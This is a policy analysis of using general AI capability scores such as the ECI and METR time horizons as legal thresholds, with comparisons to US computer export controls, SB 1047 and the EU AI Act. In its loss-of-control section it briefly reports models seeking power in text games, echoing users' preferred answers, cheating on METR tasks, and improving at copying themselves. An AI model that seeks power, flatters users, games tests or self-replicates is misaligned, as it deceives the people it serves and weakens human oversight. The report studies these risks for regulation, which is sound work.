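Even if every tester measured general capability in the same way, a regulator would learn only how capable a model is overall. Laws such as SB 53 address particular harms, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. A threshold based on a general score could cover a capable model that adds little danger, for example because its developer has removed its knowledge of dangerous biology. It could also miss a model that is weak overall but dangerous in one field, such as a small model trained to break into computer networks.

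In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns of two errors, covering a harmless model and missing a dangerous one. The first wastes the developer's money, while the second leaves the public without the protection the law was meant to provide.

### The case for a single score

Many dangerous tasks require the same abilities as ordinary work. Someone attacking a computer network has to read unfamiliar code, write programs and recover from mistakes, much as a software engineer does. If models that get better at ordinary work also get better at dangerous work, one general score could indicate many hazards, including some that have no test yet.

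Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing older models with newer ones, because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. A regulator comparing two models from the same month should expect less agreement between benchmarks.

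*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the general capability scores of 26 chat models, calculated from 12 benchmarks, with their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge. It also compared the WMDP results with training compute for the 21 models that had compute estimates.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
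|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(The paper gives these figures with minus signs because it counts less hazardous knowledge as a better score.)

These are high correlations. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of only 0.68, although a score based on 12 tests naturally predicts better than a single test.

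But training compute predicted hazardous knowledge just as well as general capability did, so these results are no reason to replace one with the other. Compute would presumably predict it less well over a longer period, as algorithms improve. The models ranged from a tiny Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, and a strong correlation is easier to find across such a wide range. All of them are far weaker than today's leading models.

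### How many kinds of ability are there?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. This method finds weighted combinations of benchmark scores that explain as much of the variation between models as possible. The first combination, which gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, explains about half of the variation. This is the general capability that the ECI is meant to measure.

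The second combination is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it when they are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining combinations were small enough to be noise.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark results look much the same either way, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence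 for the contingent world.

The difference could matter for a legal threshold. A model that is very good at hacking would also have a high ECI in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer could focus entirely on hacking and neglect mathematics, science and general knowledge. The resulting model might be as dangerous as a leading general model but score well below the threshold.

A 2026 reanalysis rebuilt the ECI with more benchmarks and with human test results, and used four dimensions instead of one. The four dimensions roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-and-answer tests. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions fall mainly under scientific knowledge, while long software tasks fall under agent tasks. This suggests that a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon and its ability to carry out a long project could improve at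 different rates.

The four-dimensional version predicted missing scores better than the one-dimensional version, but the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks. Repeated runs produced consistent dimensions only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to be better than their predecessors. The evidence that one dimension is too few is therefore stronger than the evidence that there are exactly four.

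### Time horizons in other fields

The time horizon is based on a narrower range of tasks than the ECI, since METR's tasks mostly involve software. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in other fields from nine existing benchmarks. Many of these had only overall scores available, so METR had to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. It calls the results for individual benchmarks fairly noisy.

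| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

By these estimates, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a one-to-three-minute horizon when using a computer visually, which puts computer use about two years behind software. Some of the gap may come from poor tools, because OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

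A time horizon measured on software tasks is fairly relevant to cyberattacks, which largely consist of writing code and running commands, but much less relevant to making a biological weapon, which requires laboratory work.

Task length can also be a poor measure of difficulty. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its 50% horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the best models did barely worse on questions that took people longer.

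Time horizons may also understate the risk from hazardous knowledge. An expert might answer a question about a dangerous procedure in one minute, while a novice might never find the answer. The one-minute human baseline would make the question seem easy, even though a model that answered it could provide the help the novice lacked. METR listed tests of software vulnerabilities and laboratory protocols as possible future work but did not include them in this comparison.

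### Cyberattacks advanced faster than the general index

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity alone, using tests in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

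GPT-5.5's ECI was much less surprising. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a trend of 14 points a year would put the leading score at about 160 in late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and its Pro version 161.7. GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September, only about two points above that trend.

AISI's revised estimate also shows why a regulator can't permanently match an ECI score to a level of cyber skill. An ECI gain of 14 points takes about a year. In that time, the cyber horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If legislators had used the November estimate to choose an ECI threshold for a particular cyber hazard, they would have set it too high.

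The tests were nearly too easy for the two newest models, so it is unclear how far above the trend they were. AISI has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview always completed all six and GPT-5.5 always completed five, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says it does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The change in METR's software horizons was much smaller, with a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

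The models also did well in a more realistic test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the network had no active defences, and the models began with access to it. In July, Epoch AI reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos. This suggests the skills carry over to real software, although disclosing a vulnerability usually helps defenders fix it.

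For this hazard, a specialized test gave a clearer warning than the general index. Epoch AI's separate Cyber ECI might give a similar warning.

### A laboratory trial of biological risk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work related to making viruses. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, worked alone over eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

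Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people (6.6%) who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but this difference was also not quite significant.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

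The leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer, and that demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text does. Even a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore only an indirect measure of whether a model can help someone cause harm, and a general score is less direct still.

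AISI found a larger effect on a more limited task. With access to AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This result is compatible with the trial's because writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out.

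Participants in the trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025, so the strongest models they used had an ECI of about 147 to 150. The best models of September 2026 scored about 17 points higher, and people may also have become better at using them. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is known. The trial is therefore weak evidence against covering models with an ECI of 150, and even weaker evidence about models with an ECI of 167.

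### Loss of control depends on behaviour as well as ability

The time horizon is more closely related to loss of control than to biological weapons. A model that can work for only a few minutes before making a serious mistake is unlikely to evade human oversight for long. Vanschoren includes METR's measure among the early tests for loss of control. Transformer reports that AISI has found rapid improvement in models' ability to copy themselves.

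But a model's behaviour is as important as its ability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to score higher on tests of ethical knowledge (a correlation of 0.82), but also to seek more power in text-based adventure games (0.46) and to repeat the user's preferred answer more often (0.67). The results are from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models, so these correlations may no longer hold.

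A model that reliably follows instructions and one that does not could get the same general score. METR's standard treatment of cheating could even give the less reliable model a lower score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators can therefore use a general score to judge when a loss of control might become possible, but they need other tests to judge how likely it is.

### Comparing the ECI with OpenAI's hazard levels

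OpenAI classifies its models by hazard under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could create new ones. The table compares three of the company's announcements with the approximate ECI of leading models at the time.

| Date | OpenAI's classification | ECI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | High for biology (ChatGPT agent) | about 147 |
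| February 2026 | High for cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex) | about 156 |
| September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra) | about 167 |

(The July score is for o3, converted from Ho and colleagues' original scale.)

The two "High" classifications are about nine ECI points apart. A threshold of 156 would have come too late for the biological hazard as OpenAI judged it. A legislature that wanted one threshold for both hazards would therefore have to choose the lower one, 147, even though it would have covered models more than six months before OpenAI considered the cyber hazard equally serious.

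This comparison is only illustrative, because three announcements from one company, which writes its own definitions, can't show that a particular score causes or predicts a hazard. OpenAI made both "High" classifications as a precaution, without definite evidence that the models had reached that level. The biological classification also came during Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no significant benefit from the AI models available at the time. Because the ECI rises steadily, almost any series of events in AI would appear to correlate with it.

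### Specialized biological models

A specialized model could be dangerous and still have a low score or no score. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may have a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text are the clearest examples of models that general scores miss. Such a model might predict a protein's structure or propose a new genetic sequence, but it can't answer history questions or repair software, so it wouldn't have enough suitable benchmark results for an ECI and couldn't attempt METR's tasks. A regulator therefore couldn't treat a missing score as evidence that the model was safe.

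A compute threshold can at least apply to these models, because the operations used to train them can be counted. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. SB 53's definition of a foundation model already excludes them, so replacing the law's compute threshold with a general score would not change whether they are covered.

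General models can also use specialized ones as tools. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* about current models combined with smaller, specialized tools. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialized in biology that makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing protocols. A general model might therefore score modestly when tested alone but be much more useful to an attacker when connected to such a system.

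### Using a general score as a first filter

A general score does not have to identify dangerous models by itself if it is only used to select models for more specific tests. A developer whose model was wrongly flagged would then have to do some testing instead of meeting the full set of legal duties. Vanschoren, who co-wrote Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for a composite score, recommends this approach.

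In his version, every general-purpose model first takes a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model with low scores and no warning signs is usually exempt from further testing. Stronger models then take detailed tests for particular hazards, as do weaker models intended for sensitive fields such as medicine or critical infrastructure.

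How well the filter works depends on its threshold and on how closely general capability correlates with the hazard. The table shows what share of the most hazardous tenth of models a regulator would select for testing if capability and hazard both followed a bell curve. The first correlation is the one Ren and colleagues found for cybersecurity knowledge, and the second is Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories.

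| Models selected by general score | Hazardous models found (correlation 0.86) | Hazardous models found (correlation 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 65% | 46% |
| Top 20% | 88% | 69% |
| Top 30% | 96% | 82% |
| Top 50% | over 99% | 95% |

A threshold that covers only the leading models would miss many of the hazardous ones even with the higher correlation. The filter works much better if the regulator sets the threshold low and tests more models. A low threshold also avoids the part of each scale where scores are least certain. Real results would probably be worse than the table suggests, because the table leaves out specialized models that have no score and because capability and hazard may be less closely related among models of the same generation.

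About 40 models caught up with GPT-5 within a year, so the number of models to test would grow quickly if the threshold stayed fixed. Raising the threshold would keep the number manageable, but it would exempt models that are still just as capable of helping with a weapon. This is somewhat justified if equally capable models are freely available, because regulating one more would then prevent little additional harm. But a regulator should base that decision on the hazard rather than on how far the leading models have advanced.

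The second stage also needs good hazard tests, which are less developed than general benchmarks. Vanschoren says safety benchmarks have limited coverage, and that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AISI's difficulty in measuring Mythos Preview shows that hazard tests can become saturated too. If the only available test is too easy, a regulator may learn that a model is dangerous but not how dangerous it is.

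The first stage could also use training compute, so that a model qualifies for hazard tests if it reaches the threshold for either compute or the general score. Specialized models that reach neither threshold need a separate way to qualify.

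## What has happened when lawmakers used or proposed composite capability scores?

No AI law is known to use the time horizon or the ECI, but lawmakers have used or considered similar measures. The United States controlled computer exports with a composite performance score for more than a decade. California's legislators considered a benchmark comparison in 2024, and the EU AI Act defines its most strictly regulated models partly by their capabilities.

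### Rating computers for export control

In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons, simulate nuclear tests or manage a battlefield. It rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for machines rated above a threshold, which later varied by destination.

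CTP was a theoretical speed calculated from a computer's design. The exporter worked out each processor's peak rate, counting operations on short numbers as well as long ones, then used a formula to combine the processors into one figure. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), lists a CTP of 6,500 MTOPS for one Itanium chip and 190,000 MTOPS for a popular server with 32 processors. Because no test was required, exporters could not lower a machine's score by testing it badly.

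The table shows the main changes to the threshold. The figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date of change or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
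| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in tier 3 countries had a lower threshold than other buyers until August 2000, when President Clinton set a single threshold for both. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the new threshold to the regulations that October, along with a threshold of 45,000 MTOPS for the less sensitive tier 2 countries.

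The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004, most new desktop computers had a CTP of between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the law would have covered some of them if the threshold had stayed at its 1996 level. At METR's recent doubling times, a time-horizon threshold would have to rise three or four times as fast as the CTP threshold did to keep pace with the leading models.

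But the computers below the threshold did not become less useful for military work. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2002, a civilian buyer in China could import a machine rated almost 200 times higher without an individual licence. The threshold increase that year was reportedly a response to the Itanium chip, and the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS exactly matched the rating of the popular 32-processor server.

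The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, objected that presidents had based these decisions on which computers were available rather than on what an adversary could do with them. Availability matters because an export ban achieves little if buyers can get the same machine elsewhere, but a regulator can't use it to determine which military uses become possible at 28,000 or 190,000 MTOPS. Regulators would face the same problem if they raised an ECI threshold only because leading models had improved.

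### Why MTOPS gave way to a new formula

Buyers could also avoid the threshold by connecting several smaller computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The government had no control over the individual parts. The clusters were harder to operate than to build, however, because users had to do much of the scheduling and data transfer by hand. A threshold for individual AI models could have a similar gap if running many copies of an exempt model together gives better results.

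Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was outdated because of clusters and because it did not account for new processor designs. A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense had already concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, more than a decade before the government replaced it.

One obstacle was that Congress had written the measure into a statute. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required the president to justify each increase in the CTP level for tier 3 countries and then wait six months, a period Congress later shortened to 60 days. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the act required them. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing these provisions.

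A better measure was also hard to find. One proposal was to count processors, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the industry could not agree on what counted as one. Other proposals added the speed of a computer's memory or of the connections between its parts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

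The bureau, which by then administered export controls for the Department of Commerce, adopted adjusted peak performance (APP) on April 24, 2006. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the formula in December 2005.

The bureau mainly objected that CTP gave similar ratings to computers of very different military value. Cheap mass-market processors had become good at operations on short numbers, which are useful for sound and video. CTP counted these operations, which could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific work by a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more important for national security.

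APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long and gives vector processors more weight:

APP = W × peak rate

- The peak rate is in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second.
- W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others.

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new threshold was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at a peak rate of about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 teraflops. The bureau chose the weights after comparing the two types' performance in practice, and called 0.3, the weight for ordinary machines, a rough approximation. So even this simpler measure depended on officials' judgement about which abilities mattered.

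Some of the old thresholds had no equivalent in the international agreement, so the bureau converted them using reference chips. One rule had a threshold of 6 MTOPS, close to the performance of an Intel 386. The bureau calculated that chip's APP, rounded it up to 0.00001 WT and made that the new threshold. This was easy because the 386's specifications were fixed and public. To convert a threshold from one AI capability score to another, a regulator would need reliable results for a reference model on both measures.

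APP was easier to calculate than the previous formula, but adopting it did not settle the dispute over hazards. In June 2006, GAO reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* that the president's case for the new threshold did not fully address what the 1998 act required.

### A benchmark comparison in California's SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also applied to models trained with enough computation that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would judge expected performance by the benchmarks people normally used to compare leading models.

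*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the second test was meant to keep the bill from becoming outdated by covering efficient models that a compute threshold alone would eventually miss.

The May version fixed the standard at the level of 2024. An earlier version, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, mentioned only "similar performance capabilities" and gave no year. On one reading, that standard would have risen as developers got better results from 10^26 operations.

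However, that level was unknown because no developer had yet officially reported a model that large. A developer would have had to estimate how well such a model would perform, then predict whether its own model would match it. The bill also didn't specify which benchmarks to use, how to combine them or how to run the tests. If a model matched the estimate in mathematics but fell short in coding, the bill had no rule for deciding whether it qualified.

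SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, when no score could exist. The phrase "reasonably be expected" had the advantage of relying on a forecast, which a developer can make at that stage. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a count of operations, especially when the developer making it would prefer to be exempt.

Critics worried that the test would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. They were right, because the standard was fixed at 2024 and the number of covered models could only have grown. The test was meant to have this effect. Whether that was a flaw depends on whether a model as capable as the best of 2024 is still dangerous once many developers can build one.

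Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded by replacing the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Flip" because the performance test had given the bill a second way to cover a model, while the cost test was an extra condition that narrowed its coverage.

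| Model | May 2024 version | Version with cost test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, performance matches the 2024 standard | Covered | Exempt |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costs $60 million | Covered | Exempt |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costs $150 million | Covered | Covered |

*Legal Considerations* says that the cost test changed nothing in the short term, since training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate that such training cost about $70 million suggests that the test raised the threshold slightly from the start. Under either estimate, as computation became cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to meet the cost test.

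*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepts that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm. The committee responded by letting a state regulator update the compute thresholds from 2027, but the regulator could not change the $100 million condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so an efficient model trained with that much compute would have remained exempt even if the regulator had lowered the compute threshold to cover it.

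Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no regulator or court had to interpret either version. Its successor, SB 53, has neither the performance test nor the cost test.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a capability test in force. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model with such capabilities has systemic risk, and the evaluation should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this test, but a model below that threshold can also qualify.

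The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII's seven criteria for this decision include benchmark results and the number of users. The act doesn't assign weights to the criteria.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, unlike the fixed standard in SB 1047. As those models improve, a model can stop meeting the definition without changing. As with MTOPS, this ties the law to technical progress rather than to a particular hazard.

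It is also unclear how many models count as "the most advanced". If the phrase meant only the best model, almost every other model would fall short. If it meant the best 20, a model would only need to match the twentieth. Benchmark scores can rank the models but don't determine how many belong in the group.

Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. As consolidated on July 27, 2026, the article itself still sets a numerical threshold only for training compute.

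### Turning the definition into a score

In the proposal mentioned earlier, Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how a regulator could quantify high-impact capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it in October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Outside experts wrote the proposal, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

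They suggest six public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question), GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, HumanEval (short programming problems), and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench (machine-learning projects). They say each should be widely accepted, hard enough that the best models don't already score near the maximum, and fairly cheap to run. As a rough guide, running one should cost at most $1,000 and take a skilled person at most three days.

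Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to look for separate abilities. It works in four steps.

1. The regulator collects the scores of many models on all the benchmarks.
2. It subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by the spread of its scores, so that a benchmark with widely spread results doesn't dominate.
3. It finds the first component, the weighted combination that explains the most variation, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability.
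4. It uses the resulting formula to score each model.

As a demonstration, they tested 33 models on the first four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation and gave the benchmarks these weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result (as a number between 0 and 1) by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

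GPQA Diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each percentage point does more to distinguish them. After adjusting for the spread, all four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also suggest a simpler version that averages the results and would be easier to explain to the public.

The formula requires a result for every benchmark, so a few gaps in the table were filled with estimates. The ECI can score models that took different tests, which makes it easier to maintain as benchmarks change. But a regulator that runs a small set of tests itself can make sure every model takes all of them under the same conditions.

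The regulator sets the threshold at the score of a reference model that it considers just capable enough to cover. For the demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, though they call the choice arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. GPT-4o scored 0.993, and nine of the 33 models scored at least that much.

To save money, a developer would run the tests in stages and stop if its model did badly. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt immediately. This would have spared 19 of the 33 models any further tests without exempting any of the nine above the line. The next stage exempts models that score lower than 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH Level 5 "respectively". If a model has to fail both tests to be exempt, 13 models would go on to the final stage. If failing one is enough, only 11 would.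 (Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages only as illustrations.)

### A difference of three or four exam questions

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 0.942, just below the threshold. It did better than GPT-4o on the mathematics benchmark but worse on the other three.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 69.7% | +0.099 |
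| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 41.9% | +0.065 |
| MATH Level 5 | 47.6% | 55.6% | −0.184 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 86.6% | +0.071 |
| Total | | | +0.051 |

A small improvement on one benchmark would have reversed the result:

- Gap between the models: 0.993 − 0.942 = 0.051
- Gain needed on GPQA Diamond: 0.051 / 3.27 ≈ 1.6 percentage points
- Equivalent number of questions: 0.016 × 198 ≈ 3

Mistral Large needed four more correct answers to cross the threshold. Under a law with this threshold, those four answers would have determined whether its developer had to evaluate the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents.

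The benchmark can't measure such a small difference reliably. It has only 198 questions, so for a model that scores about 42%, a new set of equally hard questions would typically change the result by about 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the gain that Mistral Large needed. Some of that change would affect both models and so cancel out. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs of GPQA Diamond, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but not the effect of which questions were chosen.

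The simple average is just as sensitive. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large about 63.5%, so three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would put Mistral Large ahead.

### Stable rankings and unstable classifications

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether changing the data would change the ranking. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

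| Change | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors of about 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed from the calculation | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the tests preliminary. The ranking is fairly stable. Removing one benchmark reversed the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs among 33 models.

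But a legal threshold depends only on how each model compares with the reference model, and models with similar scores are the most likely to switch places. Several models near the threshold could therefore cross it even if the overall ranking barely changed.

Their data show how easily this could happen. The next table shows the results of removing each benchmark in turn, keeping the other weights the same and using GPT-4o's new score as the threshold.

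| Benchmark removed | Models that change sides |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini become covered |
| GPQA Diamond | Mistral Large becomes covered |
| MATH Level 5 | Qwen2.5-72B becomes exempt |
| HumanEval | Mistral Large becomes covered |

Each of the four possible benchmark removals changes at least one model's legal status, even though the rank correlation never falls below 0.91. A full recalculation would also adjust the weights, so models closest to the threshold might be classified differently. Still, a developer in Mistral's position would have good reason to challenge the choice of benchmarks, since three of the four removals would change its model's classification.

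The demonstration also contains a more serious error. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored −2.658 because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. It ranked 31st out of 33, below Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. The company's earlier DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.827, well above the threshold. A regulator relying on these results would have exempted DeepSeek-R1 because of a fault in the test.

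Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this fault and warn that there may be others. Two more results look suspicious. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 80.5% of the programming problems but scored below 3% on each of the other benchmarks. Llama 2-7B scored 73.3% on MATH Level 5, far above GPT-4o's 47.6%, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Such errors also affect other models' scores, because the regulator calculates the averages and weights from the whole table.

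None of this rules out the method, since Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their table as a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They also acknowledge that it is not fully clear what the combined score measures, and they leave aside whether it is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

### Updates every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, possibly with the help of an expert group. Because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, the threshold would normally rise, and some models would no longer count as having them.

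Their rule may replace benchmarks too slowly. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The best HumanEval result in their table is 97.0%, so that benchmark would remain in use, even though they say it may already fail to separate leading models. The regulator could lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but would then have to justify another disputed number.

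A new benchmark would also change the scale. The score of 0.993 is meaningful only for these four benchmarks and 33 models, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and recalculate the threshold. If the developer had withdrawn that model, the regulator would need a substitute and a way to show that the two were equivalent.

Presidents Clinton and Bush changed the export threshold for tier 3 countries almost as often, five times between July 1999 and January 2002. An exporter could compare a computer's existing CTP with each new threshold, but a developer might have to run new tests after each update to find out whether the law still covered its model.

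## Can a law depend on a measure that one private organization controls?

Private ownership alone doesn't disqualify a measure, since American law relies on many privately written documents, such as electrical codes. But a builder can follow an electrical code without its publisher's help, while a capability score requires someone to test each new model. METR and Epoch AI are also private nonprofits that can revise or abandon their measures at any time. The US government owned the formula behind its export thresholds, so Congress could demand a justification when a president raised them.

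### What each organization decides alone

| Decision | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the test | Chooses the tasks and estimates the human time for most long ones | Chooses the benchmarks and adjusts for faulty questions |
| Which models get a score | Tests notable models when it has the capacity | Scores models released since 2023 that have enough results |
| Corrections | Decides when to change the tasks or the fitting method | Decides when to change the data, the method or the anchors |
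| Publication date | Publishes when it trusts the estimate | Updates the index periodically |

Neither organization is known to have promised to continue its measure for a fixed period.

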